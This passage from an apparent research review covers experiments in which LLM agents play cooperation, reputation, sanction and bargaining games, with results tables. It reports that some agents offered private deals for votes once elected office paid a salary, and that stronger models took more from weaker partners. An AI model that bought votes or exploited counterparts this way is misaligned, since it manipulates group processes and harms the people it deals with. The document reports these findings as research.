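In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six recent models on four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. All six defected throughout in the one-round versions. The researchers then had the same players meet repeatedly without knowing which round would be the last. In another version, players changed partners every round but could see each new partner's past interactions. In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a player who betrays a cooperator gets 3. A player who betrays a cooperator therefore gets 1 more in that round but, if betrayal ends cooperation for good, 1 less in every later round. Under that condition,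 cooperating gives a higher expected total whenever another round is more likely than not.

Repeating the game produced cooperation, but cooperation fell sharply when co-players varied, and contracts and third-party mediators worked better than repetition. The models justified most of their choices at least partly by their own payoff. They never cooperated in the one-round games, so a general habit of being agreeable cannot explain their cooperation in repeated games. The threat to defectors was milder than exclusion, because other players could stop cooperating with them but could not remove them.

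When partners change, cooperation depends on indirect reciprocity, in which agents help those who have helped others. Under the simplest rule, image scoring, agents judge one another only by their past actions, so an agent that refuses to help a free-rider looks like a free-rider itself. Under more elaborate norms, agents avoid this problem by also considering whom the agent refused.

In *Emergence of Reputation-Based Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Horibe, Itao and Toyokawa (2026) had agents play a donation game and pass their strategies from one generation to the next. Models differed more than tenfold in how well their populations resisted free-riders. Populations that strictly excluded defectors resisted best, while following one of the more elaborate norms did not predict resistance. This is a correlation across models, which may also differ in other ways. The result also concerns which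 strategies survive, and a population can eliminate free-riders without any agent becoming more generous for fear of exclusion.

An earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) also let strategies evolve. Cooperation increased over the generations among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those built on GPT-4o. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) notes that the experiment's design could not rule out that the models drifted toward certain strategies whenever they wrote new ones, whether or not those strategies earned more.

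In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), self-interested agents shared open-ended gossip about how others had behaved. They cooperated more and earned more in total than agents that could not gossip, and they gradually ostracised persistent defectors. The version without gossip is a useful control, but it does not separate the incentive to protect a reputation from the benefit of knowing whom to avoid, which could raise payoffs even if nobody behaved better. Differences between models are more direct evidence of a strategic response. Models with stronger reasoning cooperated more in line with their incentives, while chat models often cooperated even when it was against their interest.

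The system in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) also lets agents cut ties with those they distrust. Cooperation held up in all three scenarios. But the system combines reputation records, gossip and disconnection, so the result does not show how much the threat of disconnection contributed.

Both systems have gossip built in, and agents may gossip less in systems that aren't designed for it. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026) found less gossip on Moltbook, an online community of AI agents, than on PTT, a comparable forum for people.

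### Trust carried from one negotiation to the next

Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, extended the construction-project game of Abdelnabi and colleagues into TASMAN, in which the same five parties negotiate 20 projects in a row. Each project has 1,024 possible deals. The parties take turns proposing for up to 15 rounds, and a deal passes when four of the five accept it. One party secretly wants every negotiation to fail. Each project has at least seven deals that the four honest parties could all accept, so they can always reach a deal without the fifth.

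After each negotiation, every agent updates a private trust score between 0 and 1 for each of the others, starting from 0.5. The researchers tested three methods, in which the agent counts good and bad behaviour and a formula calculates the score, the agent follows a rubric of five measures, or the agent chooses its own criteria. With the rubric or its own criteria, the new score is 0.7 times the old score plus 0.3 times the latest judgement. An agent judged at 0.1 after the first negotiation therefore drops from 0.5 to 0.38. Transcripts do not carry over, so the scores are an agent's only record of earlier negotiations.

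The main results are for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, both with reasoning on. GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-V4 Flash already reached agreement in more than 94 percent of negotiations, which left little room for improvement. In the main setting, agents gave the blocker the lowest score in 82.5 to 100 percent of assessments by the fifth negotiation. Votes also varied with the scores. When an offer met their minimum, voters accepted it 46 to 58 percent of the time from a proposer they trusted and 19 to 42 percent from one they distrusted.

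But the scores alone never significantly raised the number of agreements, and 47 to 65 percent of negotiations still failed. Sarker and colleagues then gave Grok agents the same scores, this time with advice on how to use them. The table shows the results for groups with one hard bargainer, an agent instructed to hold out for more than its minimum.

| How agents formed the scores | Agreement with scores alone (%) | Agreement with the same scores and advice (%) |
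|---|---|---|
| Counts of good and bad behaviour | 35.5 | 66.0 |
| Rubric | 37.0 | 65.0 |
| Own criteria | 45.0 | 61.5 |

By this measure, Grok could have avoided at least 30 to 47 percent of its failures by using what it already knew better. Agents that had advice while forming their scores, whether they used counts or their own criteria, had gains over their fallback payoffs that were 43 to 45 percent larger than those of agents without scores.

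The advice alone did not produce this result. Agreement was 45.5 percent with neither scores nor advice, 49 percent with advice and every score fixed at 0.5, and 55.5 percent with advice and random scores. The increase with random scores could be due to chance, but it reduces the advantage that can be credited to the real scores. In groups with two hard bargainers, advice raised Grok's agreement by only 3.5 to 8 percentage points, which could also be due to chance, and made no clear difference for Gemini.

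Many negotiations failed by a single vote. The blocker was almost certain to refuse, so under the four-vote rule each honest party held a veto. In about 90 percent of Gemini's failed negotiations with two hard bargainers, one of them joined the blocker in rejecting an offer that every honest party could have accepted. These voters had usually identified the blocker, but only 0.8 percent recognised in their reasoning that their own vote was decisive. Ali's proposers made a similar mistake when they ignored a veto they could have predicted. The instruction to hold out may explain some of the rejections, but it does not explain why the voters failed to see that their vote was decisive.

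TASMAN cannot show whether the threat of losing trust improves behaviour. No agent can be removed, the scores are private, and the blocker prefers failure to any deal, so losing trust gives it no reason to cooperate. Comparing negotiations with and without scores shows how much trust helps a group, but not whether the threat of losing it deters anyone. To test deterrence, an experimenter would tell only some agents that their partners will remember how they behaved.

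### Managers who can fine and be voted out

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a manager to the five-player public goods game described above. The manager sees what each player contributed and can spend up to 10 tokens on fines and 10 on rewards. Each token spent on a fine takes 3 tokens from a player, and each token spent on a reward gives a player 3. Complete free-riding gains a player 13.6 tokens, so a fine that costs the manager 5 tokens and the player 15 is enough to deter it. The budget covers two such fines per round. Even a selfish manager has a reason to spend tokens this way, because a player who switches from giving nothing to giving everything adds 6.4 tokens per round to the manager's payoff.

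The researchers ran the game for 20 rounds with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus, and told each agent to maximise its own earnings. They counted any contribution above zero as cooperation. In groups of Grok agents, cooperation rose from 16 percent without a manager to 100 percent with one. But the games with managers also allowed messages, so these comparisons provide little evidence about the effect of fines. In a separate experiment, messages alone raised Grok's cooperation from 4.5 to 95 percent. Qwen cooperated 62 percent of the time with messages alone and 56 to 76 percent with messages and a manager.

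Groups that mixed five of the six models provide a cleaner test, because they could exchange messages whether or not they had a manager. With an elected manager, every mix cooperated at least 99 percent of the time. Without one, cooperation hardly changed in the mix that left out Qwen but fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in the five that included it. In groups with both Qwen and Grok, the two models' contributions fell toward zero by the last round. This is good evidence that the manager restrained the models most inclined to free-ride, but it doesn't show whether the fines, the rewards or the elections themselves were responsible. The researchers ran each condition only five times and did not report how much the results varied.

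Managers could also lose their position, because the group voted on the job every five rounds, but they rarely did. When all the agents ran on the same model, the first elected manager won every later election, and in mixed groups the manager changed in only 4 of 48 elections. Seyedin and colleagues also tested permanent managers, and workers cooperated more under them than under elected ones. These results give no sign that the threat of losing the job made managers more effective, although workers' contributions are only an indirect measure of effectiveness.

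When elected office came with a salary of 5 tokens per round, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok began to offer private deals for votes, which they had never done without the salary.

### Choosing a group with sanctions

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play 15 rounds. In each round, the agents chose between a group whose members could punish and reward one another and a group without sanctions, then decided how much of their 20 tokens to contribute to their group's pool. In the group with sanctions, each token a member spent on another either removed 3 tokens from that member or gave them 1. The prompts described the rules but didn't set a goal. The human figures come from a 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach.

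| | Average contribution (out of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions (%) | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer (%) | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93 in the final rounds | Near 0 in the final rounds | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100 | 0 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59 | 0 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98 | 0 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98 | 0 | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70 | 30 | 0.88 |
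| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100 | 0 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43 | 7 | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48 | 51 | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28 | 69 | 0.60 |

The reasoning models, at the bottom of the table, contributed less than the others, and three of them often gave almost nothing. In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that the group without sanctions had no way to enforce cooperation, so contributing nothing would maximise its payoff. This reasoning about the incentive is sound, but o1-mini had chosen to join that group. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini with high reasoning come from one run each.

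Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did not assign agents to groups or run the game without sanctions, so they cannot show whether sanctions raised contributions. Agents that intended to contribute may have preferred the group that could reward them. GPT-4o mini chose the group without sanctions 41 percent of the time but never gave 5 tokens or fewer, so it evidently did not need the threat of sanctions. The models may also have recognised the experiment. The prompt opened by naming the public goods game, a phrase that a model probably knows from its training data, according to *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026).

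The later *Bias Cascade* (2026) reports a public goods game run with and without punishment. Without it, contributions fell from 46 percent of the endowment to zero over five rounds. When agents could punish, contributions rose from 49 to 56 percent and stayed there, with no further punishment after the first. A credible threat should work this way, but the figures come from a single run.

### Removal by rule and by choice

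*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) introduces Exclusion, a game in which agents must vote members out one at a time until only a few remain. Each group has between 9 and 25 agents, drawn from up to five families of open-weight models, and each removal requires about two-thirds of the votes. The group succeeds or fails as a whole, so an agent loses nothing by being removed.

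The researchers varied what agents could see about one another's model family and measured how closely the voting blocs matched the families, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). The match was between 0.02 and 0.08 without family labels and between 0.55 and 0.76 with them. It was almost as high when the labels were false. Agents sided with those who shared their label, although the game gave them no reason to. Similar but weaker blocs formed when the agents had to elect a leader instead.

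Every version of Exclusion included the threat of removal, so there was no condition without it for comparison. Agents also had no opportunity to misbehave, so the threat had nothing to deter. Where conduct did matter, voting based on labels would weaken discipline, because good behaviour would give agents less protection from removal.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents choose whether to remove anyone from the group. Five agents share a fishery for up to 12 rounds, and each needs seven fish per round to stay in the game. The fish that remain after each catch double in number, up to a limit. With a limit of 100, the agents can keep taking 50 fish per round and need only 35. In the harshest version, the limit falls to 56, so they can keep taking only 28, enough for four agents. Agents propose laws as short computer programs,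 preview their effects and pass them by majority vote. Laws can cap catches, impose penalties, share savings or exile members. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Mistral Large 3.

When fish were plentiful, 75 percent of groups with laws survived all 12 rounds without anyone starving, compared with 52.5 percent of groups without laws. This difference could be due to chance, given the number of comparisons in the analysis. In the harshest version the figures were 2.5 percent and zero.

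Exile probably contributed little to any improvement. Laws that would exile a named agent made up 16.9 percent of proposals, and only 1.6 percent of those passed. In the public goods example with p = 0.9, a free-rider facing a 1.6 percent chance of exclusion would lose less than 2 tokens on average and gain 13.6. Rehm's comparison groups had no laws, and he ran no version that banned only exile, so the experiment cannot show whether the possibility of exile restrained anyone's fishing.

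Many of the proposed exiles would have been poor deterrents anyway, because their purpose was to reduce the number of agents that needed fish. In the harshest version, 118 proposals named the agents to be removed, and 91 of those would have removed at least two at once, often including the agent that made the proposal. Agents facing removal voted for these proposals 6 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for agents that would have stayed.

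Agents responded to the risk of being removed when they could see it. Qwen 3.5 122B supported its own proposal 85 percent of the time when the preview named another agent for removal, but 3 percent of the time when the preview named Qwen. In a separate test, Rehm held repeated votes on one exile law and varied when it took effect. The law passed 8 percent of the time when the preview named the agent to be exiled, and 55 percent of the time when the removal would happen later and the ballot named nobody.

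The goal in the prompt had an even larger effect. Under severe scarcity, agents accepted their own removal in 34 percent of votes with no added instruction, 91 percent after a note about duty to the community, and 2.5 percent after a note about self-interest.

Procedure also affected support for removal. Some voters read a note saying that removal required a documented violation and a prior warning, and the law they were voting on met neither requirement. Their support for removing another agent fell by 28 points, compared with 10 points when the note said that the agent would not survive. A law that exiled only proven overfishers might therefore win more votes, and it would better test whether exile disciplines agents.

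Mistreatment by the group can also make an agent less cooperative. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) tested 15 recent models with a script in which two members of an agent's own group targeted it while the rest went along. Afterward, 12 of the models gave much less than in neutral rounds to group members who had played no part. Thirteen kept 8 or 9 of their 10 points for themselves instead of giving more to another group. The agents had done nothing to deserve this treatment, so the result may not apply to punishment for free-riding. Still, a group that targets the wrong member risks losing that member's contributions.

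## How far models turn what they know into bargaining gains

Suppose a car buyer would pay $3,000 extra for a luxury interior that costs the seller $1,000 to provide. To profit from this, the seller has to notice that the buyer's agreement depends on the interior, predict how much more the buyer would pay for it, and make an offer based on that prediction. Offering the interior for an extra $2,500 earns the seller $1,500 and leaves the buyer $500 better off. A seller who adds the interior without raising the price may have noticed and predicted correctly, but loses $1,000.

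Models can fail at any of these steps. The proposers that ignored vetoes in Ali's games failed to predict, while the TASMAN agents that identified the blocker and still voted down workable deals failed to use what they knew. A bad deal alone does not reveal where the failure occurred, but an experimenter can find out by supplying the missing knowledge. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERMS-Bench*, had 13 models haggle over a price with a simulated opponent. The researchers set the opponent's price limit, urgency and bargaining style and hid them from the model. Let N be a model's average payoff without help, P its payoff when the prompt gives the exact probabilities of the hidden traits, R its payoff when the prompt reveals the traits, and B the payoff from the best possible play. Then

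B − N = (P − N) + (R − P) + (B − R).

Here P − N is the loss from poor inference, R − P the loss from uncertainty that remains even after perfect inference, and B − R the loss from failing to act well on full information. The strongest models nearly always reached a deal when one was possible, but they differed in how much they gained and in how well they judged their opponents.

### Knowing what the buyer wants

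Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, simulated a car sale between two copies of Qwen3-235B and repeated it with DeepSeek-R1, both 2025 models that write out their reasoning. The buyer and seller had to agree on ten terms, including price, delivery date, interior and warranty. Each side scored a contract by a weighted sum of its terms, using private weights drawn at random for each negotiation. They rescaled the scores so that 0 was the value of walking away and 1 was the value of that side's ideal contract. In some conditions, a model's prompt also classed the other side's priorities as critical, important or flexible.

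| Who saw the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13 |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12 |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22 |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14 |

There is no sign that telling only the seller what the buyer wants helped the seller, though a seller with that knowledge should be able to charge for it. Informing only the seller raised the buyer's score by 0.07 and lowered the seller's by 0.04. With 100 negotiations per condition, the buyer's gain is unlikely to be chance, but the seller's loss could be. These scores leave out failed negotiations, which were more common when only the seller was informed. If each failure counts as 0, the buyer's gain disappears (0.56 compared with 0.57) and the seller's loss grows (0.31 compared with 0.39).

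The informed agents had taken in the information. Another language model read the agents' reasoning after each turn and listed which terms they thought the other side cared about, and in which direction. By the middle of the negotiation, more than 70 percent of informed buyers' beliefs correctly named one of the seller's five most important terms and its direction. Sellers' accuracy rose more slowly. Uninformed agents also did better than chance, so they learned something from the conversation alone. Informed agents, however, could score well by repeating the list in their prompt. The study did not measure whether they could predict which offers the other side would accept, so part of their difficulty may have been in predicting responses as well as in choosing offers.

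To see how agents used their beliefs, the researchers compared each offer with the same agent's previous one. For a term f that the agent's reasoning mentioned, let Δ be the change in the offer and d be +1 or −1, depending on which way the agent believed the other side wanted the term to move. The size of the concession was

c = sum of max(0, d × Δ) over the terms mentioned.

A seller that moves both price and delivery date a tenth of their range toward what it thinks the buyer wants has a concession of 0.2, the sum of the two moves. Own gain was the average change in the agent's own most important terms, with moves in its favour counted as positive. When an agent made a concession, its own gain on that turn was usually near zero or negative, and agents that had the list when the other side did not tended to get the least in return.

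An agent that opens by asking for its ideal contract can only move down from there, so low own gain does not prove that it bargained badly. The final contracts are better evidence. When the two sides wanted different car models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91 percent of cases. Prices differed by less than $1,000 on average between sellers that gave up their preferred model or interior and sellers that got theirs, so sellers that conceded the interior got little or no extra money for it.

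The final price depended strongly on the first price proposed and only weakly on how much either side cared about price. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) also found that opening offers strongly predicted final agreements when the leading models of the time played three other bargaining games.

Cosentino and colleagues then tried to make the agents trade by requiring both sides, before each offer, to name a term to concede, a term to demand in return and a concrete package. When both sides also had the lists of priorities, the share of failed negotiations rose from 13 to 20 percent. That change could easily be chance, although the researchers call the fall in deals substantial. In two runs of an identical setup, with no lists and no trade plan, 13 and 5 percent of negotiations failed.

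The plan did not make the contracts more efficient either. A contract is efficient if no change would help one side without hurting the other. The average distance from the nearest efficient contract was 0.053 without the plan and 0.058 with it. The lists of priorities had reduced this distance from 0.084 to 0.053. The agents could use information about each other to find better joint deals, but sellers could not use it to improve their own position. Because both sides followed the plan, the experiment does not show whether an agent with a plan would do better against one without.

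In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had more success with help that continued from round to round. They gave models one module that tracked what the other side seemed to want and another that set goals and tactics for each round. In a job-offer negotiation between two copies of a model, this raised GPT-4.1 from 81 to 90 percent of the largest possible joint gain and Claude Opus 4.5 from 80 to 90 percent. GPT-5 rose only one point, from 96 percent. Business students who negotiated in pairs averaged 87 percent. These figures measure joint gain, so they do not show whether the modules helped one side gain at the other's expense.

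Poor arithmetic may explain some of the weaker models' difficulties. Across several negotiations, Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5's calculations were accurate 99.6 percent of the time and GPT-4.1's only 5.4 percent. An agent can understand its partner and still choose the wrong offer if it miscalculates the value of a contract. The car sale gave agents many chances to make this mistake, because they had to weigh changes across ten terms.

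In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. They trained simple decoders to read hidden facts about a game, such as an opponent's habits or cards, from the models' internal activity. In four of five tests, the decoders were more accurate than the models' own answers. Choosing the best move given the decoded facts would have raised the models' payoffs in about 95 percent of games. Yet the models did not play consistently better when the researchers put those facts into the prompt. This suggests that the models had trouble choosing good moves even when given the decoded facts. In the simplest games, however, the prompt allowed only a one-letter answer, so the models could not work out their choice in writing.

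### Trading chips with two rivals

A group of agents can do well together even if each one bargains badly. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, tested this in a three-player trading game. Each player starts with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, while each player has a private value for every other colour, drawn at random between $0.10 and $1.00. Players take turns proposing trades, three times each. The other two answer at the same time, and if both accept, one of them is chosen at random to make the trade.

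The researchers ran 144 games with 216 people, who could earn money from their trades. They then ran games from the same starting positions with separate groups of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Bayesian agents (programs written for this game). The language models' basic prompts closely followed the instructions given to people. Both models date from May 2024, several generations ago.

A Bayesian agent starts with the known range of chip values and rules out values that do not fit the other players' acceptances and rejections. It then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain, which is its own gain multiplied by the probability that someone accepts. An ultimatum proposer makes the same calculation when it maximises (1 − s)F(s), except that the Bayesian agent updates its estimate of F as the game goes on.

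With three colours of chip, GPT-4o groups achieved 62 percent of the largest possible joint gain and human groups 59 percent. Across games with two, three and four colours, Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42 to 45 percent and the Bayesian agents 74 to 80 percent.

GPT-4o and people reached similar totals in different ways. People usually asked for about as many chips as they offered, and most of their proposals would have earned them money. The models' proposals would often have earned them little or even lost them money, and some offered five chips for every one requested. Other copies of the same model readily accepted these proposals. GPT-4o also tended to commit its chips early, which left it unable to make better trades later. Prompting the model to write several proposals and choose among them did not substantially improve the results.

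The joint gain does not reflect these concessions because a trade's price only moves money between the two players. If a blue chip is worth $0.20 to its owner and $0.90 to another player, selling it creates a joint gain of $0.70. At a price of one green chip, worth $0.50, the seller gains $0.30 and the buyer gains $0.40. At two green chips, the seller gains $0.80 and the buyer loses $0.10, which still totals $0.70. Because GPT-4o played only against itself, anything one copy gave away went to another copy, so the experiment cannot show how much GPT-4o would have lost to a tougher player.

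The Bayesian agents also had an advantage because they assumed that other players would accept any profitable trade, and their partners were copies of themselves, which did accept such trades. People who object to unfair offers might have refused many of their proposals.

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews 15 comparisons and concludes that models are consistently fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people. A proposer in an ultimatum game would fit that description by offering half, which is fair, or by offering the smallest coin, which is close to equilibrium. The review therefore does not show that models generally concede too much.

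### Partners that follow a script

When every player can adapt, it is hard to say what the best reply would have been. An experimenter can avoid this problem by scripting all the players but one. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) did this with five models that a company might plausibly deploy in large numbers: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. It used the versions of Qwen and Grok that do not reason before answering.

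In their game, six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, all players keep what they have left. If it falls short, they all lose everything with probability p. A player that contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, keeps 20 if the group succeeds. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40(1 − p) on average, which is more than 20 when p is below one half. The basic prompt described the pool as a "climate account" that the group "must" fill, and did not give the player a goal.

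When the models played with copies of themselves, all except Grok contributed about 20 units at every positive level of risk, and Grok usually contributed more. Only GPT-5.6 Luna stopped contributing when the risk was zero and the money protected nothing. When asked separately, Haiku, Gemini and Luna usually identified whether paying an equal share or paying nothing would earn more on average. Their answers changed with the risk, but their contributions hardly did. A player that strongly dislikes risk might pay to avoid even a small chance of losing everything, but this cannot explain paying when there is no risk.

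Part of the problem was that the earlier prompt didn't give the models a goal. When a new prompt said that only the player's own cash payoff mattered, Haiku and Gemini contributed almost nothing at zero risk, but still about 20 units at a risk of 10 percent. Only Luna adjusted to the size of the risk as its payoff required, contributing 7.7 units at 10 percent and 20.1 at 90 percent. Qwen contributed slightly more at high risk than at low, but its groups never reached the target.

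The researchers then paired each model with five scripted partners, using the basic prompt. If the partners never contribute, the model cannot reach 120 by itself. If they always contribute 4, the pool reaches 120 after six rounds without the model's help. In both cases the model earns most by contributing nothing. The model is not told that its partners follow a script, so some early contributions could be a reasonable way to learn about them. Once the pool has reached 120 or can no longer reach it, further contributions are wasted. The table shows the average units each model contributed per game before and after that point.

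| Model | Before: partners give 0 | Before: partners give 4 | After: partners give 0 | After: partners give 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.7 | 14.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.6 | 10.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.8 | 12.3 | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 19.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

Luna came closest to the best reply when its partners were generous. Haiku and Gemini contributed more than Luna but nearly always stopped once the outcome was settled. Grok and Qwen kept contributing after that point, and Qwen gave more in total to partners that contributed nothing (30 units) than to partners that always gave the maximum (20 units). The prompt listed past contributions without adding them up, so arithmetic errors may explain some of the wasted contributions.

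All the models except Grok clearly responded to their partners. Across the scripts in which partners gave a fixed amount, the kind of partner explained 69 to 92 percent of the variation in these models' contributions. Risk explained at most 5 percent, even including its interaction with the kind of partner, whereas it would have explained half of the variation for a player that always chose the best reply. The models played exactly optimally in 186 of 1,000 scripted games, and in all of those the best reply was the equal share, which they tended to contribute anyway.

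In other games, the researchers mixed players from two models. Most models contributed less as the number of Grok players rose, though Qwen did not. Each of the other models earned more than Grok on average. Luna contributed only 10.5 units alongside five Grok players and cut back even when the pool was not yet full. Haiku and Gemini saved money mainly by stopping once the pool was full.

Qwen, by contrast, tended to contribute nothing in the last round. When the pool needed one more round of equal shares to reach the target, Qwen withheld its share in 92 percent of cases. Groups of six Gemini players always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

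Qwen's habit usually lowered its expected payoff, although it looks like free-riding. A player that has paid 2 units in each of nine rounds has 22 left. If the others pay again, paying secures 20, while withholding leaves 22(1 − p) on average, where p is the risk of losing everything. Withholding is therefore worse whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9 percent, and the risk in the mixed games was always at least 10 percent. Withholding would make sense only if another player was likely to withhold too, as Qwen's own copies usually did.

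### What a determined opponent can take

A strategy is exploitable if knowing it lets an opponent earn more than in equilibrium. Foster's Row players, for example, chose Top at least 95 percent of the time when its prize was highest. A Column player that knew this could always choose Right and earn at least 1.95 on average, compared with 1.5 in equilibrium.

*Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, measures how far models turn what they know into gains in auctions, markets and public goods games. It compares the models' play with a calculated equilibrium and tests them against rational and adversarial opponents. The models conceded too much and were vulnerable to anchoring (the pull of an opening number) and to pressure.

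In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (2025), Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues studied models that had to divide a set of items that each side valued differently. They treated the choice of which model to send to bargain as a move in a larger game, and estimated how each model fared against the others. They then identified that game's equilibria, in which no party would gain by sending a different model.

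Giving in to pressure can be the right choice. If an opponent will never accept less than 80 of 100 points, the best reply is to take the remaining 20. But a negotiator known to give in will attract rigid demands. A good test would therefore include some opponents that cannot lower their demands and others that only pretend they cannot, and check whether the model tries to tell them apart before it concedes.

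Newer models seem hard to exploit when the rules are clear and one side's gain is the other's loss. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) generated new card betting games so that models could not rely on remembered solutions. They told 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, to win as many chips as they could on average. In 27 games for which the researchers calculated the equilibrium, the strongest models earned about as much as equilibrium play would, while weaker models lost to it.

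Equilibrium play in these games protects a model without requiring it to predict what a particular opponent will do, but it does little to exploit the opponent's mistakes. Models earned about 0.7 more chips per game when they were told the strategy of an opponent that followed a fixed program. Without that information, reasoning about an unknown opponent in single deals did not yet improve their results.

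The disclosure result contrasts with that of the car sale, where information about the buyer did not help the seller. The seller received the buyer's priorities but still had to work out which offers the buyer would accept, whereas the card players received the opponent's strategy, which told them how the opponent would act. The games and models also differed, but the comparison suggests that models can use a good prediction more easily than make one from a list of priorities.

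### Stronger models against weaker ones

In December 2025, *LLM Rationalis?* concluded that models' ability to negotiate "does not improve with better models". A much larger 2026 study, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, contradicts this. The researchers ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models. Groups of up to ten models divided items, bargained over treaties or decided which public projects to fund. The researchers measured capability by each model's rating on LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers.

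More capable models reached more efficient deals but also took more from weaker partners. Play shifted from fair to exploitative within the range of current leading models. A company that switches to a stronger negotiating agent may therefore increase the total gain yet leave the other side worse off. Longer reasoning did not reliably improve results, and *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* adds that greater capability did not always help when the parties' interests conflicted strongly.

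An earlier thesis version, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), explains how the study judges fairness. For items and treaties, the fair deal is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over their fallback payoffs. If two parties with fallbacks of zero split a sum of money and care only about how much they get, each gets half. For public projects, the standard is Lindahl cost sharing, in which parties pay according to how much they benefit. Anything a model takes beyond its fair share under these standards counts toward an exploitation index.

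The thesis lists treaty bargaining among the games with the strongest signs of exploitation, while the conference version reports that differences in capability affected outcomes less in treaty bargaining than in the other two games. Both versions report that stronger models generally gain more, but it is less certain which kinds of negotiation protect weaker parties.

A stronger model can earn more without predicting its partner any better. If a weaker model offers five chips for one, as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes did, any opponent that accepts will profit. Better arithmetic would also help. An LMArena rating measures how much people like a model's answers, so comparing models by rating cannot identify which ability produces the advantage. *TERMS-Bench* could help identify it, because its method keeps the opponent fixed and measures inference separately from the use of information.

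Direct evidence also shows that some newer models do not simply give in. In *PieArena*, GPT-5 bargained over the price of a property with business students finishing a negotiation course and took 60.3 percent of the available gain on average. GPT-5 was always the buyer, which may have raised its share. In a job negotiation with several terms, where GPT-5 had the extra modules and the students had received specific coaching, GPT-5 took 46.2 percent, which was not clearly different from the students' share.

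The claim that language models in general cannot turn what they know into bargaining gains is out of date. In short hold-up games with fully stated rules, newer models almost always protected themselves from a low offer. GPT-4o's generous chip trades are poor evidence about models released more than two years later.

The finding of a specific weakness in the car sale has not been superseded in the same way, because stronger models' larger gains do not show that they would use what they learn about a partner over a long conversation with many terms to get a better deal. In the collective-risk results, also from October 2026, several models could identify the higher-payoff choice but did not make it. However, these were cheaper models, and stating the goal clearly changed what most of them did when there was no risk. Repeating the car sale with the strongest current models, with only one side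 informed and explicitly instructed to maximise its own score, would test the remaining weakness directly.

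## Where the behaviour comes from

A language model may make the same offer as a strategist because it recalls a published game, imitates human habits, obeys the prompt or has a fixed preference for fairness. In each case, its behaviour depends on something other than the consequences of its choices. An experimenter can test each explanation by changing the relevant factor while keeping those consequences the same.

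### Recognising the game

A model that relies on recall should play differently when a famous game appears in disguise. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) tested this on four open models from 2024, using the prisoner's dilemma. Two copies of a model played 50 rounds, and the prompt asked for an action without any reasoning. The original prompt named the game and stated that mutual defection was its equilibrium. The researchers removed these clues one at a time, then replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square". The table shows how often the first player cooperated.

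| Version of the game | Llama 3 8B (%) | Llama 3 70B (%) | Qwen2.5 32B (%) | Qwen2.5 72B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Equilibrium not stated | 3 | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| Game not named | 51 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Not named, payoffs changed | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 |
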